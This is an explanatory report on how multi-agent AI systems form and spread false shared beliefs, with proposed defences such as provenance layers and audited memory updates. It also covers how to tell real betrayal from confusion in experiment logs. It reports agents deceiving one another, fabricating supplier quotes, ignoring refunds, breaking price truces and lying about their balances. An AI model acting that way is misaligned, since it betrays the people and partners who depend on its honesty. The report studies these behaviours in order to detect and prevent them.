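One trust-game experiment used false histories. The researchers kept the prompt at 80 rounds but replaced the oldest 78 with invented rounds in which both players cooperated. Cooperation rose substantially in all five models, and it rose less when more of the real history was left in place. The length of the record was therefore not the main problem. The experiment also shows that events that never happened can change how agents treat a partner. The invented events were all friendly, but replacing cooperative rounds with invented defections would show how far a false memory of betrayal can damage cooperation between agents that have never wronged each other.

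## Correcting a shared false belief

The simplest way to correct a false belief is to tell the agents that it is false. In the contact-list episode, several people told them this repeatedly, but AI Digest reports that the agents searched for four days before accepting that the list had never existed.

A denial in the chat enters each agent's context once, among many other messages, and soon drops out unless the agent writes it down. The false claim returns at the start of every session because it is in every agent's memory file. Even an agent that records the denial normally adds it to the end of the file, so the old line stays until the next rewrite. The empty file with "93" in its name also remained, giving the agents another reason to look for its contents.

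Suppose a denial has an 80% chance of persuading each of four agents, independently. The chance that it persuades all four is 0.8⁴, or 41%. Otherwise, at least one agent still believes the claim. In the earlier example of how a claim spreads, a single believer had a 37% chance of persuading each of the others in one round. Agents that have just heard a denial may be harder to persuade, but they may forget the denial while the believer still has its note.

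Agents can also explain away a denial. Kozobarich describes Village agents that spent a day searching for a document they had hallucinated. When people told them it didn't exist, they took this for gaslighting. They treated the logs of their own searches and discussions as evidence that the document was real. Claude Opus 4.5 later wrote in a history of the Village that the agents chose to "trust their collective experience over official pronouncements".

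Agents may accept a correction but not record it in their notes. During the role-playing-game project, the group voted out a second copy of Opus 4.5, which ran in different software, after it had a technical failure. An organiser explained the next day that the failure was real. The agents acknowledged this but let the vote stand, and one wrote in its memory that the copy had been "falsely claiming platform issues".

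### A false correction

On 27 November 2025, an agent in the Village gave up a true belief rather than a false one. A reader had asked on Claude Opus 4.5's blog whether its training to follow instructions made it gullible. Opus 4.5 replied and told the other agents. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which thought the comment was on its own blog, searched its four posts and found nothing. At 10:54 it announced the day's fourth "false completion", a task that an agent wrongly believes it has finished. It warned the others that agents can sincerely believe in events that never happened.

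Three minutes later, Opus 4.5 told the group that it might have hallucinated its reply. At 10:58 it correctly noted that the comment would be on its own blog, not Sonnet's. This fully explained why Sonnet's search had failed, but Opus 4.5 checked anyway. The blog site showed a "1" beside the comment icon, and clicking the icon opened an empty reply box. Opus 4.5 took the empty box as proof that it had never replied, told the others, and replied again.

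When Opus 4.5 opened the post's main page, it saw both replies. It still published a new post saying that it had imagined the first one, although it mentioned in the same post that an earlier reply had turned up. A reader then pointed out that it hadn't hallucinated anything, and just after noon Opus 4.5 corrected itself in the chat.

A warning about hallucination can therefore become a shared false belief itself. Sonnet 4.5's general point was true and its tone was careful, so other agents had little reason to doubt its specific claim. Opus 4.5's announcement then looked like confirmation, although Opus had checked only because of Sonnet's warning. The reader's correction was more useful than a plain denial because it pointed to two replies that anyone could open.

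How much a failed search should lower an agent's confidence that a reply exists depends on how likely the search was to find an existing reply. Suppose Opus 4.5 was 95% sure that it had replied. Sonnet searched the wrong blog, so its search would have failed whether or not the reply existed, and Opus should still have been 95% sure. If the confusing reply box would have hidden an existing reply half the time, Opus's own failed search should have lowered its confidence only to about 90%.

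Something similar happened in the game where agents secretly rolled a die to choose saboteurs. Kozobarich reports that Sonnet 4.5 accidentally announced in the chat that it was a saboteur, then denied having said so. Claude Opus 4.6 produced the timestamped logs, but Sonnet insisted that the others were confusing its private memory with its public messages. Some agents couldn't find the announcement, and the group lost confidence in the evidence even though it was correct. Opus 4.5, which had been the first to notice the announcement, apologised for "amplifying unverified information".

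Models can make the related mistake of treating an unsupported claim as false, even in a simple logic puzzle. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026) withdrew information that had supported an answer and then asked the question again. In one puzzle, about whether a bald eagle was blue, two Qwen models recognised that nothing now established the claim, but answered "false" instead of the correct "unknown". This puzzle was selected because the models made many errors on it, so it doesn't show how common the mistake is. But an agent that reasons this way will treat every claim without a source as a hallucination, including true claims whose sources it has forgotten.

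### Checking the event log before acting

An event log can settle many disputes about private events, but only if agents consult it. Village agents can search their shared history, yet Kozobarich finds that they have hardly made it part of what they remember and use.

Requiring a check before certain actions, such as emailing an outsider or spending money, would help. According to AI Digest, agents in the Village must now get the organisers' approval before writing to anyone who hasn't written to them first. Agents submit the recipient and the text, and the organisers approve the message only if it would be of substantial value to the recipient. The organisers don't specifically check whether the message is true, but the rule would give a person the chance to stop emails like those about Heifer.

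An agent also has to look for evidence of the event itself, because agents may have discussed an imaginary event at length. If an agent asked the Village's search tool what had happened to the contact list, the model behind the tool would find days of messages about recovering it. The agent should instead ask who supplied the names, and in which message. In the Heifer case, the agent would need the charity's original email. When a search finds nothing, the agent should say where it looked, so that others can spot a mistake like Sonnet 4.5's.

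### Recording provenance

Recording where each claim came from could stop agents from counting copies of it as separate evidence. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* compared rules for deciding which claims may enter a shared memory. Groups of six agents worked for six rounds with invented facts and falsehoods, and a separate model then answered questions from the shared memory.

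Some rules merged near-identical reports and required support from more than one source. Depending on the model, they admitted 12% to 31% of false claims but only 5% to 13% of true ones. They stopped word-for-word copies but usually admitted reworded ones. With one such rule, the final answer repeated the falsehood in 68% of those cases.

The researchers also tried a rule that had perfect information about who had copied whom. It rejected every copy, reworded or not, but admitted false claims with two independent sources 95% of the time. Knowing who copied whom lets the rule count a claim's sources, but not check whether they are right.

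A rule that favoured official sources did better overall. The final answers contained a falsehood in 6% to 9% of cases, and were right in 58% to 65% of the cases that had a true answer to find. But the rule relied on labels, so when a reworded copy of a false claim was labelled as coming from an official register, the final answer repeated the claim 70% of the time.

Requiring two sources is especially awkward for private events, which often have only one witness. The rule would have kept o3's contact list out of memory, but it would also have rejected a true report from the only agent that had read an email. For such claims, it makes more sense to count all the copies as one report and check it against the original message.

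### A provenance layer between agents

Xie and colleagues built software that sits between agents and screens every message before delivery. It keeps a lineage graph, a record of each claim's source, its time and the other claims that support or contradict it. The graph separates confirmed claims from unverified ones, and the software handles a message in four steps:

1. It splits the message into small claims that it can check separately.
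2. It labels a claim green if confirmed claims imply it, red if they contradict it, and yellow if they do neither.
3. Depending on the mode, it checks none, some or all of the yellow claims against a knowledge base, with the help of a language model.
4. It delivers the message if no claims are red. Otherwise it returns the message to the sender with the conflicting evidence and asks for a rewrite.

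Unresolved yellow claims can go through with a warning, but they don't count as confirmed in the graph. If a sender keeps repeating a red claim, the software eventually removes it from the message.

Xie and colleagues tested the layer on three frameworks, MetaGPT, AutoGen and LangGraph, by inserting false claims into messages. The table shows how often the finished work was free of the false claim, how often it was also usable, and the average cost of each result that was both.

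| Defence | Clean | Clean and usable | Tokens | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent reviews its own messages | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| Layer, no checks against the knowledge base | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Layer, checks claims from central agents | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Layer, checks every yellow claim | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |
| Separate guard that judges whole messages | 79% | 11% | 19,902 | 99 |

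Most of the benefit came without any lookups. Checking every yellow claim raised the clean share by only five percentage points and used 2.7 times as many tokens.

Some results were well below the averages. In LangGraph, the mode that uses the fewest resources kept the false claim out of the finished work in only 58% of runs when the claim was presented as company policy. The averages also include tests of bare claims, which made up a third of the total and seldom affected the finished work even without a defence. Leaving those tests out lowers the three averages only slightly, to 86%, 90% and 93%.

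Detecting false claims wasn't enough. When Xie and colleagues switched off the blocking and rewriting but kept the checks, only 3% of results were clean, about the same as with no defence. When they instead stopped splitting messages into separate claims, 40% were clean.

The layer may also have slowed the spread without stopping it. In LangGraph, the cheapest mode lowered β, the chance of passing the claim on, from 0.42 to 0.07, and final coverage fell from 80% to 18%. But the estimated rate at which agents dropped the claim, δ, was zero, so the condition for growth still held. The claim might have spread further in a longer run, though δ is hard to estimate when few agents hold the claim. The possibility of further spread matters for groups like the Village that run for months.

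For private events, the layer would need access to the agents' emails and logs, because no general knowledge base contains what Heifer wrote. If the layer wrongly confirmed a claim, it could also make the confusion worse, because it would then label later copies of the claim green.

### A checker that has not read the discussion

An agent that reviews its own message has already read whatever misled it. This may be why self-review worked poorly in Xie's tests. When false claims were presented as policy, self-review kept them out of the work in 5% of MetaGPT runs and 1% of LangGraph runs. A checker that sees only the claim and the original evidence can't be influenced by how many agents already agree.

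The comparison doesn't isolate this advantage, because the provenance layer also kept a record of confirmed claims and could block messages. The separate guard in the table also checked messages from outside, but it replaced any it flagged as unsafe with a placeholder. This kept many false claims out of the finished work but usually left the agents without a usable result.

A fresh checker also needs its own source. Kozobarich describes an experiment in which two agents correctly rejected an attempt to trick them. But both had relied on the same identity signal, which could have been compromised, and they treated their agreement as a second check. In the Heifer case, a checker would have needed the charity's email, because with only Sonnet 4.5's summary it would probably have approved the claim that Heifer had reviewed the tool.

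### Auditing changes to memory

Li and colleagues propose checking a claim before an agent stores it as a basis for later decisions. A language model turns an incoming message into a proposed update and lists the evidence for it. Other software identifies the original sources, treats reports with a common origin as dependent, and compares the proposed update with the agent's existing beliefs. This software can accept the update, reduce its size, hold it for verification, or reject it. Each decision goes into a record that people can inspect.

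The size of a permitted change depends on the evidence. If an agent's commitment to a claim is a number, one update can move it by at most

B = ηQ(1 − u)(1 − r)

Q is the quality of the evidence, u is the uncertainty about the claim, and r is the pressure in the message, such as urgency or repetition. All three range from 0 to 1, and η sets the overall scale. If Q falls below a minimum, the system doesn't store the update.

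This example uses η = 1 and u = 0.2. A calm message with the original email attached might have Q = 0.9 and r = 0.1, so it could change the commitment by up to 0.65. An urgent warning with little evidence might have Q = 0.2 and r = 0.6, so it could change the commitment by at most 0.06, even if it passes the minimum. Sonnet 4.5's alarm about a false completion would probably have been this kind of warning.

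Ten such warnings could still add up to 0.64, so the system also keeps a history of changes and compares their total with all the evidence received so far. This could catch a claim that grows in small steps, as Heifer's supposed approval did.

Li and colleagues tested the system over four rounds with an agent running on GPT-4o-mini. The attacks included several reports from the same origin, repeated persuasion, and a trusted source whose claims gradually changed. The table shows how many unsafe updates the agent stored and how many legitimate updates each defence blocked.

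| Defence | Unsafe updates stored | Legitimate updates blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74 of 240 | 0 of 219 |
| List of trusted original sources | 24 of 240 | 0 of 219 |
| Trained provenance classifier | 20 of 240 | 10 of 219 |
| Proposed system without the origin and history checks | 74 of 240 | 0 of 219 |
| Full proposed system | 0 of 240 | 0 of 219 |

The legitimate updates included well-supported corrections, so the system didn't protect existing beliefs simply by refusing to change them. The two checks were clearly responsible for the result in this test. But the attacks were designed to exploit the weaknesses those checks address, and the system could rely on its records of where messages came from. Li and colleagues leave forged records and damaged registries for later tests.

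In a separate test on deceptive requests involving images, a stricter setting reduced the share of deceptive cases in which an unsafe response got through from 6.7% to 1.8%, but raised the share of harmless cases wrongly blocked from 3.0% to 18.7%. The paper doesn't measure how much time or computation the verification adds, so its overhead can't be compared with that of Xie's layer.

### Rewriting memory files

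Screening new claims doesn't remove false ones that agents have already stored. Someone has to find and change every note that repeats the false claim, rewords it, or draws a conclusion from it. For example, deleting "Birch missed the budget meeting" does little good if "Birch is unreliable," which an agent inferred from it, stays in the file.

*Is this machine playing?* provides some evidence that such changes help with errors that arise naturally. The researchers erased the false rule about building towers. In another case, an agent recorded that a rock in its simulated world couldn't be placed, but later tried again at a greater height and succeeded. The agents rarely deleted anything from their memory files, which grew steadily over 30 hours. Each agent was also alone, so no other agent could put an erased belief back.

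Automatic updates can be unreliable even when the evidence is clear. *KEEPER* (2026) describes an agent that was in a kitchen with an empty metal pot, but its notes listed its location as the bathroom and the pot's contents as an unknown substance. One update corrected the location but kept the false claim about the pot, although the same observation contradicted both. Later, the notes had the wrong location again. The claim about the pot remained after several observations of it empty, then became vague and disappeared without being corrected. This was one run chosen for illustration, but it shows why someone should check the notes after an update and again later.

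Replacing a false note is safer than deleting it. If the organisers only removed the contact list from an agent's memory, the next message about it could reintroduce the claim. A useful replacement would be a note that o3 invented the list, another agent created the empty file, and nobody ever collected 93 contacts. Ideally, the organisers would change all the agents' files while the agents weren't running, and delete or relabel the empty file at the same time. Otherwise, an agent with an old note could persuade the others again.

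### Binding records for agreements

Agreements are easier to check if they must all go through one system. Alder could enter a proposal with the date, time and purpose of the budget meeting, and Birch would have to accept the same text. If either changed the terms, both would have to accept again. The agents would act only on agreements that both had accepted in the system. Set procedures also helped Anthropic's shop agent in Project Vend, and Emergence World already blocks some actions unless another agent consents.

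With such a compulsory register, a missing entry would mean that there was no binding agreement. In an ordinary chat, by contrast, Birch can't tell whether it never accepted the meeting or accepted it and forgot to make a note. With the register, agents could still suggest meetings informally, but nobody could fairly accuse a colleague of missing one.

The register should also show whether an agent can do what it promises. If Birch promises to send figures on Thursday, the system could require a scheduled task before it accepts the entry. For a project that needs money, the system could check the account and reserve the amount. Without these checks, agents could still agree to empty promises and imaginary budgets.

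A binding record can't make an agent honour a real agreement. Claude Opus 4.6 knew that it had borrowed mana and still refused to repay it. With such a record, the other agents could have checked the loan's terms when they began to describe requests for payment as an attack. Preventing the refusal would have required a stronger mechanism, such as automatic repayment.

### How the remedies compare

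Most of the strong results come from experiments with planted errors. The Mandela-effect study, for example, tested its defences against groups that had been told to mislead.

| Remedy | Evidence | Main cost or weakness | Errors tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking the event log | Village agents often catch mismatches within a session | Agents seldom search, and a failed search can mislead them | Natural, without a controlled comparison |
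| Counting copies once | Perfect copying records stopped every copy | Practical filters missed rewording and rejected most true claims | Planted only |
| Xie's provenance layer | 89% to 94% clean results | 1.7 to 4.5 times the tokens of self-review | Planted only |
| Li's audited updates | No unsafe updates in 240 cases | Needs trustworthy source records; running cost unknown | Planted only |
| Rewriting memory files | Agents performed better after an erased false belief | Tested on agents working alone | Natural |
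| Binding agreement records | No direct test on phantom agreements | Agents can still break real agreements | None |

Planted errors may be harder to stop than natural ones in some respects. Xie's most successful false claims were disguised as company policy or urgent security advice, while an agent's accidental error may look less convincing. But researchers know exactly which claim they planted and when, whereas the Heifer claim changed as it spread and began with a real email that the agents could cite. A filter might stop "Heifer is using our tool" but accept "Heifer engaged with our outreach", the weaker claim from which the others grew.

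## Reading betrayal and conflict in experimental records

Researchers often measure conflict in a simulation by counting accusations, broken alliances or hostile acts. Some of these begin with a false belief. If Alder accuses Birch of missing a meeting that nobody arranged, the count rises by one, although Birch did nothing wrong. If Alder then retaliates, the count rises again, this time for a truly hostile act. A reader could wrongly conclude that the model tends to betray its partners, when its main problem is that it keeps poor notes.

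The opposite mistake is to excuse deceit as confusion. An agent that breaks a promise for profit can look forgetful, and may even say it forgot. Better records would help a confused agent but do little about one that breaks agreements on purpose.

### Checking one accusation

A researcher with the event log can check an accusation in four steps:

1. Find the alleged agreement. The log should contain an offer and an acceptance by the other side. If there is no acceptance, the accusation rests on a phantom agreement.
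2. Compare the original terms with what each side later wrote in messages and memory files. The earliest difference shows where the terms changed.
3. Check the alleged breach against the accused agent's recorded actions, including whether the deadline had passed.
4. Trace any false claim back to the agent that first made it, and look at what was in that agent's context at the time.

In the budget example, the first step already clears Birch, because nobody accepted Alder's suggestion. Birch's apology came after the supposed meeting, so it can't count as an acceptance. In the Manifold loan case, the procedure would confirm the loan and the refusal to repay it, but not the impersonation.

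The fourth step also helps separate lies from mistakes. If the agent's context contained only the false version, the agent probably made the claim in good faith. If the context contained the truth, the agent may have overlooked it or lied, and a written plan to mislead would be strong evidence of a lie. When the log is incomplete, the right verdict may be "unknown".

### An invented example with 40 accusations

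Suppose researchers run 200 episodes, find 40 in which one agent accuses another of betrayal, and report a betrayal rate of 20%. They then check the log and find that 22 accusations rest on a real breach, 10 on an agreement nobody made, and 8 on misremembered terms. The betrayal rate falls to 22 out of 200, or 11%. The other 18 accusations are evidence of confusion, mostly on the part of the accusers.

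Even the 11% rate needs careful interpretation, since some of the 22 agents may have broken an agreement because their own notes had the terms wrong. Counting accusations also leaves out breaches that nobody noticed. If the researchers read 40 of the 160 episodes without an accusation and found two breaches, they could expect about eight in all 160, which would raise the rate to 15%.

The rate also depends on how often agents make agreements. If they made one in only 88 of the 200 episodes, the 22 known breaches would be 25% of agreements. A model that seldom makes agreements will have a low breach count even if it breaks most of them.

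### Breaches that were real

In Vending-Bench Arena, a competitive version of Andon Labs' vending-machine test, models run rival businesses for a simulated year. In the runs reported in July 2026, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 could email one another under pseudonyms, according to Vending Times (2026). TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports Andon Labs' finding that Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one.

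One of Sol's breaches is easy to check because the models explicitly agreed on an exact minimum price. In a TechCrunch account summarised by Reece (2026), all three models were paying $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14. A memory error is a poor explanation for a price one cent below the minimum Sol had just proposed.

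The reports on Opus 5 don't suggest confusion either. It made up competitors' quotes when negotiating with suppliers. In one run it reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money and tokens because there was no clear penalty. Over six runs it refunded customers $8.54, while Sol refunded $655. At one point Opus 5 recognised that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, an American competition law, but it later proposed similar schemes.

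The press reports give counts of 11, two and one but not the number of truces each model made, so Opus 5 may have had more chances to break one. Breaking a truce that keeps prices high can also be bad faith towards a rival and still benefit customers. The fabricated quotes and ignored refunds are clearer evidence of harmful conduct.

An experiment can also rule out confusion by design. In *Four Bridges* (2026), only one agent knows which room is deadly. The informed agent behaved deceptively in anywhere from 6% of runs (GPT-5.6 Terra) to 100% (Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6). Opus 5 proposed the deadly room to another agent in 90% of its runs. Grok more often kept quiet or endorsed a plan that put another agent there. A model may deceive in a game when it wouldn't in ordinary work, but the informed agents weren't mistaken about the room.

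### When words and actions differ

Many studies infer deception from a mismatch between what an agent says it will do and what it does. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) compared agents' stated intentions with their next actions in a sustainability game. It counted 44% of the statements as lies when agents had no permission to lie and 65% when they had permission. The paper concludes that permission strengthens an existing tendency to deceive. But an agent that stated its plan honestly and then changed it would produce the same mismatch. The paper classed only about 0.4% to 2% of statements as backstabbing, meaning that the agent broke a stated peaceful commitment.

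Asking agents for a private plan first gives better evidence. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents write a private plan, make a public announcement and then act, over ten rounds of six games. They counted a broken announcement as premeditated if the private plan already differed from it. In the games with the most broken announcements, more than 90% were premeditated, so forgetfulness explains few of them. The researchers caution that a written plan is still text generated by the model and doesn't verify its intent.

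Their results are also evidence against treating betrayal as a fixed trait. Claude Opus 4.6 kept every announcement in one game and broke 61.9% in another. GPT-5.2 broke 96.7% of its announcements in a game where diners split a bill, and it had planned nearly all of those breaks. But in a game where one player must make a sacrifice or everyone loses, only 4.5% of its broken announcements were planned.

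A broken announcement doesn't always hurt anyone. In the restaurant game, Llama 4 Maverick agents usually announced that they would order an expensive meal and then ordered a cheap one. They broke 98.4% of their announcements, yet earned an average of 2.99 points each, compared with 2.00 when everyone orders the expensive meal. The rules also made announcements non-binding, and only some models treated them as commitments, so a false announcement in the log isn't necessarily a broken agreement.

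Most of the same researchers then tested whether the method itself had produced so much planned deceit. In *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss* (ICML 2026), Shi, Zhang and colleagues put GPT-5.4 agents in a resource-gathering simulation. The agents could write messages with any content, and their prompts didn't mention deception or strategy. The researchers classified 28.65% of messages as deceptive among agents with aligned goals, 21.65% among competitive agents and 19.31% in mixed groups.

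Aligned agents had 4.23 rounds of impulsive deception for every premeditated one, while competitive agents had about four premeditated rounds for every impulsive one. Premeditated deception mostly took the form of silence, and 61% to 93% of premeditated rounds contained no deceptive message. Shi and colleagues conclude that a test's design affects which kinds of deception it can detect, and that classifying messages does not detect agents that withhold information.

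Agents with aligned goals have little obvious reason to mislead one another, so it's worth checking whether some of their false messages were mistakes. This means comparing each message with what its sender had seen, as well as with the true state of the simulation. If an agent reports a food supply that another agent has used up, the report is false but may be honest. Fabrication rose two- to sevenfold from the early to the late rounds as the settlement became depleted. Agents may have lied under pressure, although later rounds also gave them a longer history to misremember. The reported figures don't show that the agents were confused, so they don't justify dismissing the finding of deception.

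### Checking labels against the log

*TerraLingua* (2026) describes a simulated world in which agents gather food, give or take energy and leave written notes for others. Claude models read the logs afterwards and tag behaviour such as conflict, deception and coalition-forming. For individual agents, the models then check the tags against the raw log and correct errors. Conflict and deception were rare, which the paper attributes to training that makes models cooperative.

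One case of deception was plainly deliberate. An agent left a note called "FoodWarning1", which said food was reportedly sparse in the south. The agent wrote in its private reasoning that it had created the note "to mislead others" and give itself a clear path.

A correct tag may still leave out how a conflict began. The agent being11 announced that it was taking another five units of energy from being14, which took energy back and called this self-defence. Being11 then created a note named "interaction_log" to document their "mutual energy theft". An agent that relied on that description could think both were equally responsible, but the simulation's own log records who took energy first.

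The paper illustrates how agents formed a coalition with a message in which one agent greets two others and says it is ready to collaborate. This message is only an offer, so a researcher would need to find the replies and establish what the agents had agreed to do before calling a later departure a betrayal.

In the Emergence World study, Akkil and colleagues ran five simulated towns of ten agents each for 15 days. Four towns used a single model, and the fifth used a mixture. The researchers counted a crime only when an agent successfully used a tool to punch someone, steal credits or burn a building, so false accusations couldn't raise the count. Gizmodo reported 683 crimes in the Gemini town. *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society* (Angelo, 2026) reported 180 in the Grok town and called Claude the safest.

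These acts were real, but the totals don't show why the agents committed them. In the mixed town, a Claude agent called Kade threatened a Gemini agent, Flora, and stole from it twice. Flora had burned down Kade's home twice and the library twice, so Kade had a real grievance. Akkil and colleagues interpret this as evidence that an agent's behaviour depends partly on the agents around it. Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* reports another explanation from the project's researchers, that the agents had ample time to develop distinct traits. Neither explanation requires the agents to have held a false belief.

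Counting complaints to the town's police would have been less reliable because victims had little reason to report real crimes. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), a follow-up study, notes that reporting a crime had no effect and that no crime led to punishment.

Deception was harder to count because agents can lie in ordinary messages. Akkil and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash review more than 70,000 actions, then checked everything it flagged as deceptive against payment records and other logs.

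| Town | Flagged | Confirmed deception | Declared experiments | Not deception | Impossible to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 29 | 18 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed | 28 | 12 | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Gemini | 16 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| Grok | 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The check confirmed 39 of the 70 flags that remained after excluding 11 declared experiments, in which agents spread false claims to see how others would react. Some of the rejected flags were false accusations. In one case, an agent complained that another had stolen five credits and started a fire. The reviewing model labeled the complaint a fabrication, but the records showed that it was true.

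The check also confirmed deceit in the Claude town, which had no crimes. Agents there repeatedly said they had no credits and would shut down, while their accounts still held credits. The 29 flags came from only about six episodes, because the same claim sent to five agents counted as five flags.

Akkil and colleagues also considered honest error as an explanation. An agent in the Grok town begged for a credit while holding about 15. They ruled out an outdated balance in its prompt because the agent kept making such claims for too long.

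### False statements that may have been honest

A log can show that a statement was false without showing that the speaker knew it. In the mixed town, a payment by an agent called Genome failed, and two seconds later Genome announced that it had sent the credit. Akkil and colleagues count this as deception. Genome may have lied, or it may have written the message without taking the failure into account. Its context when it wrote the message would be better evidence of which happened than the payment record alone.

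The case for confusion is stronger with an agent called Lux v1.07. Residents of the mixed town had proposed creating Lux, and the town hall marked the proposal as implemented, but Lux never appeared. The survivors spent several days preparing for its arrival and published a welcome letter. They also had a tool named after Lux, which agents used three times. Akkil and colleagues list a claim about Lux as misinformation, which they define as spreading claims known to be false. The claim was false, but an agent that trusted the town hall's record could have believed that Lux existed.

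Akkil and colleagues labeled the Gemini town "shared hallucination with sustained conflict", which means that its agents kept up elaborate stories that the records don't support while crimes continued to accumulate. The label doesn't require the stories to have caused the crimes, and they present their observations as illustrations rather than causal claims. To show that the stories led to crimes, researchers would need to trace individual thefts or fires to a false belief about the victim.
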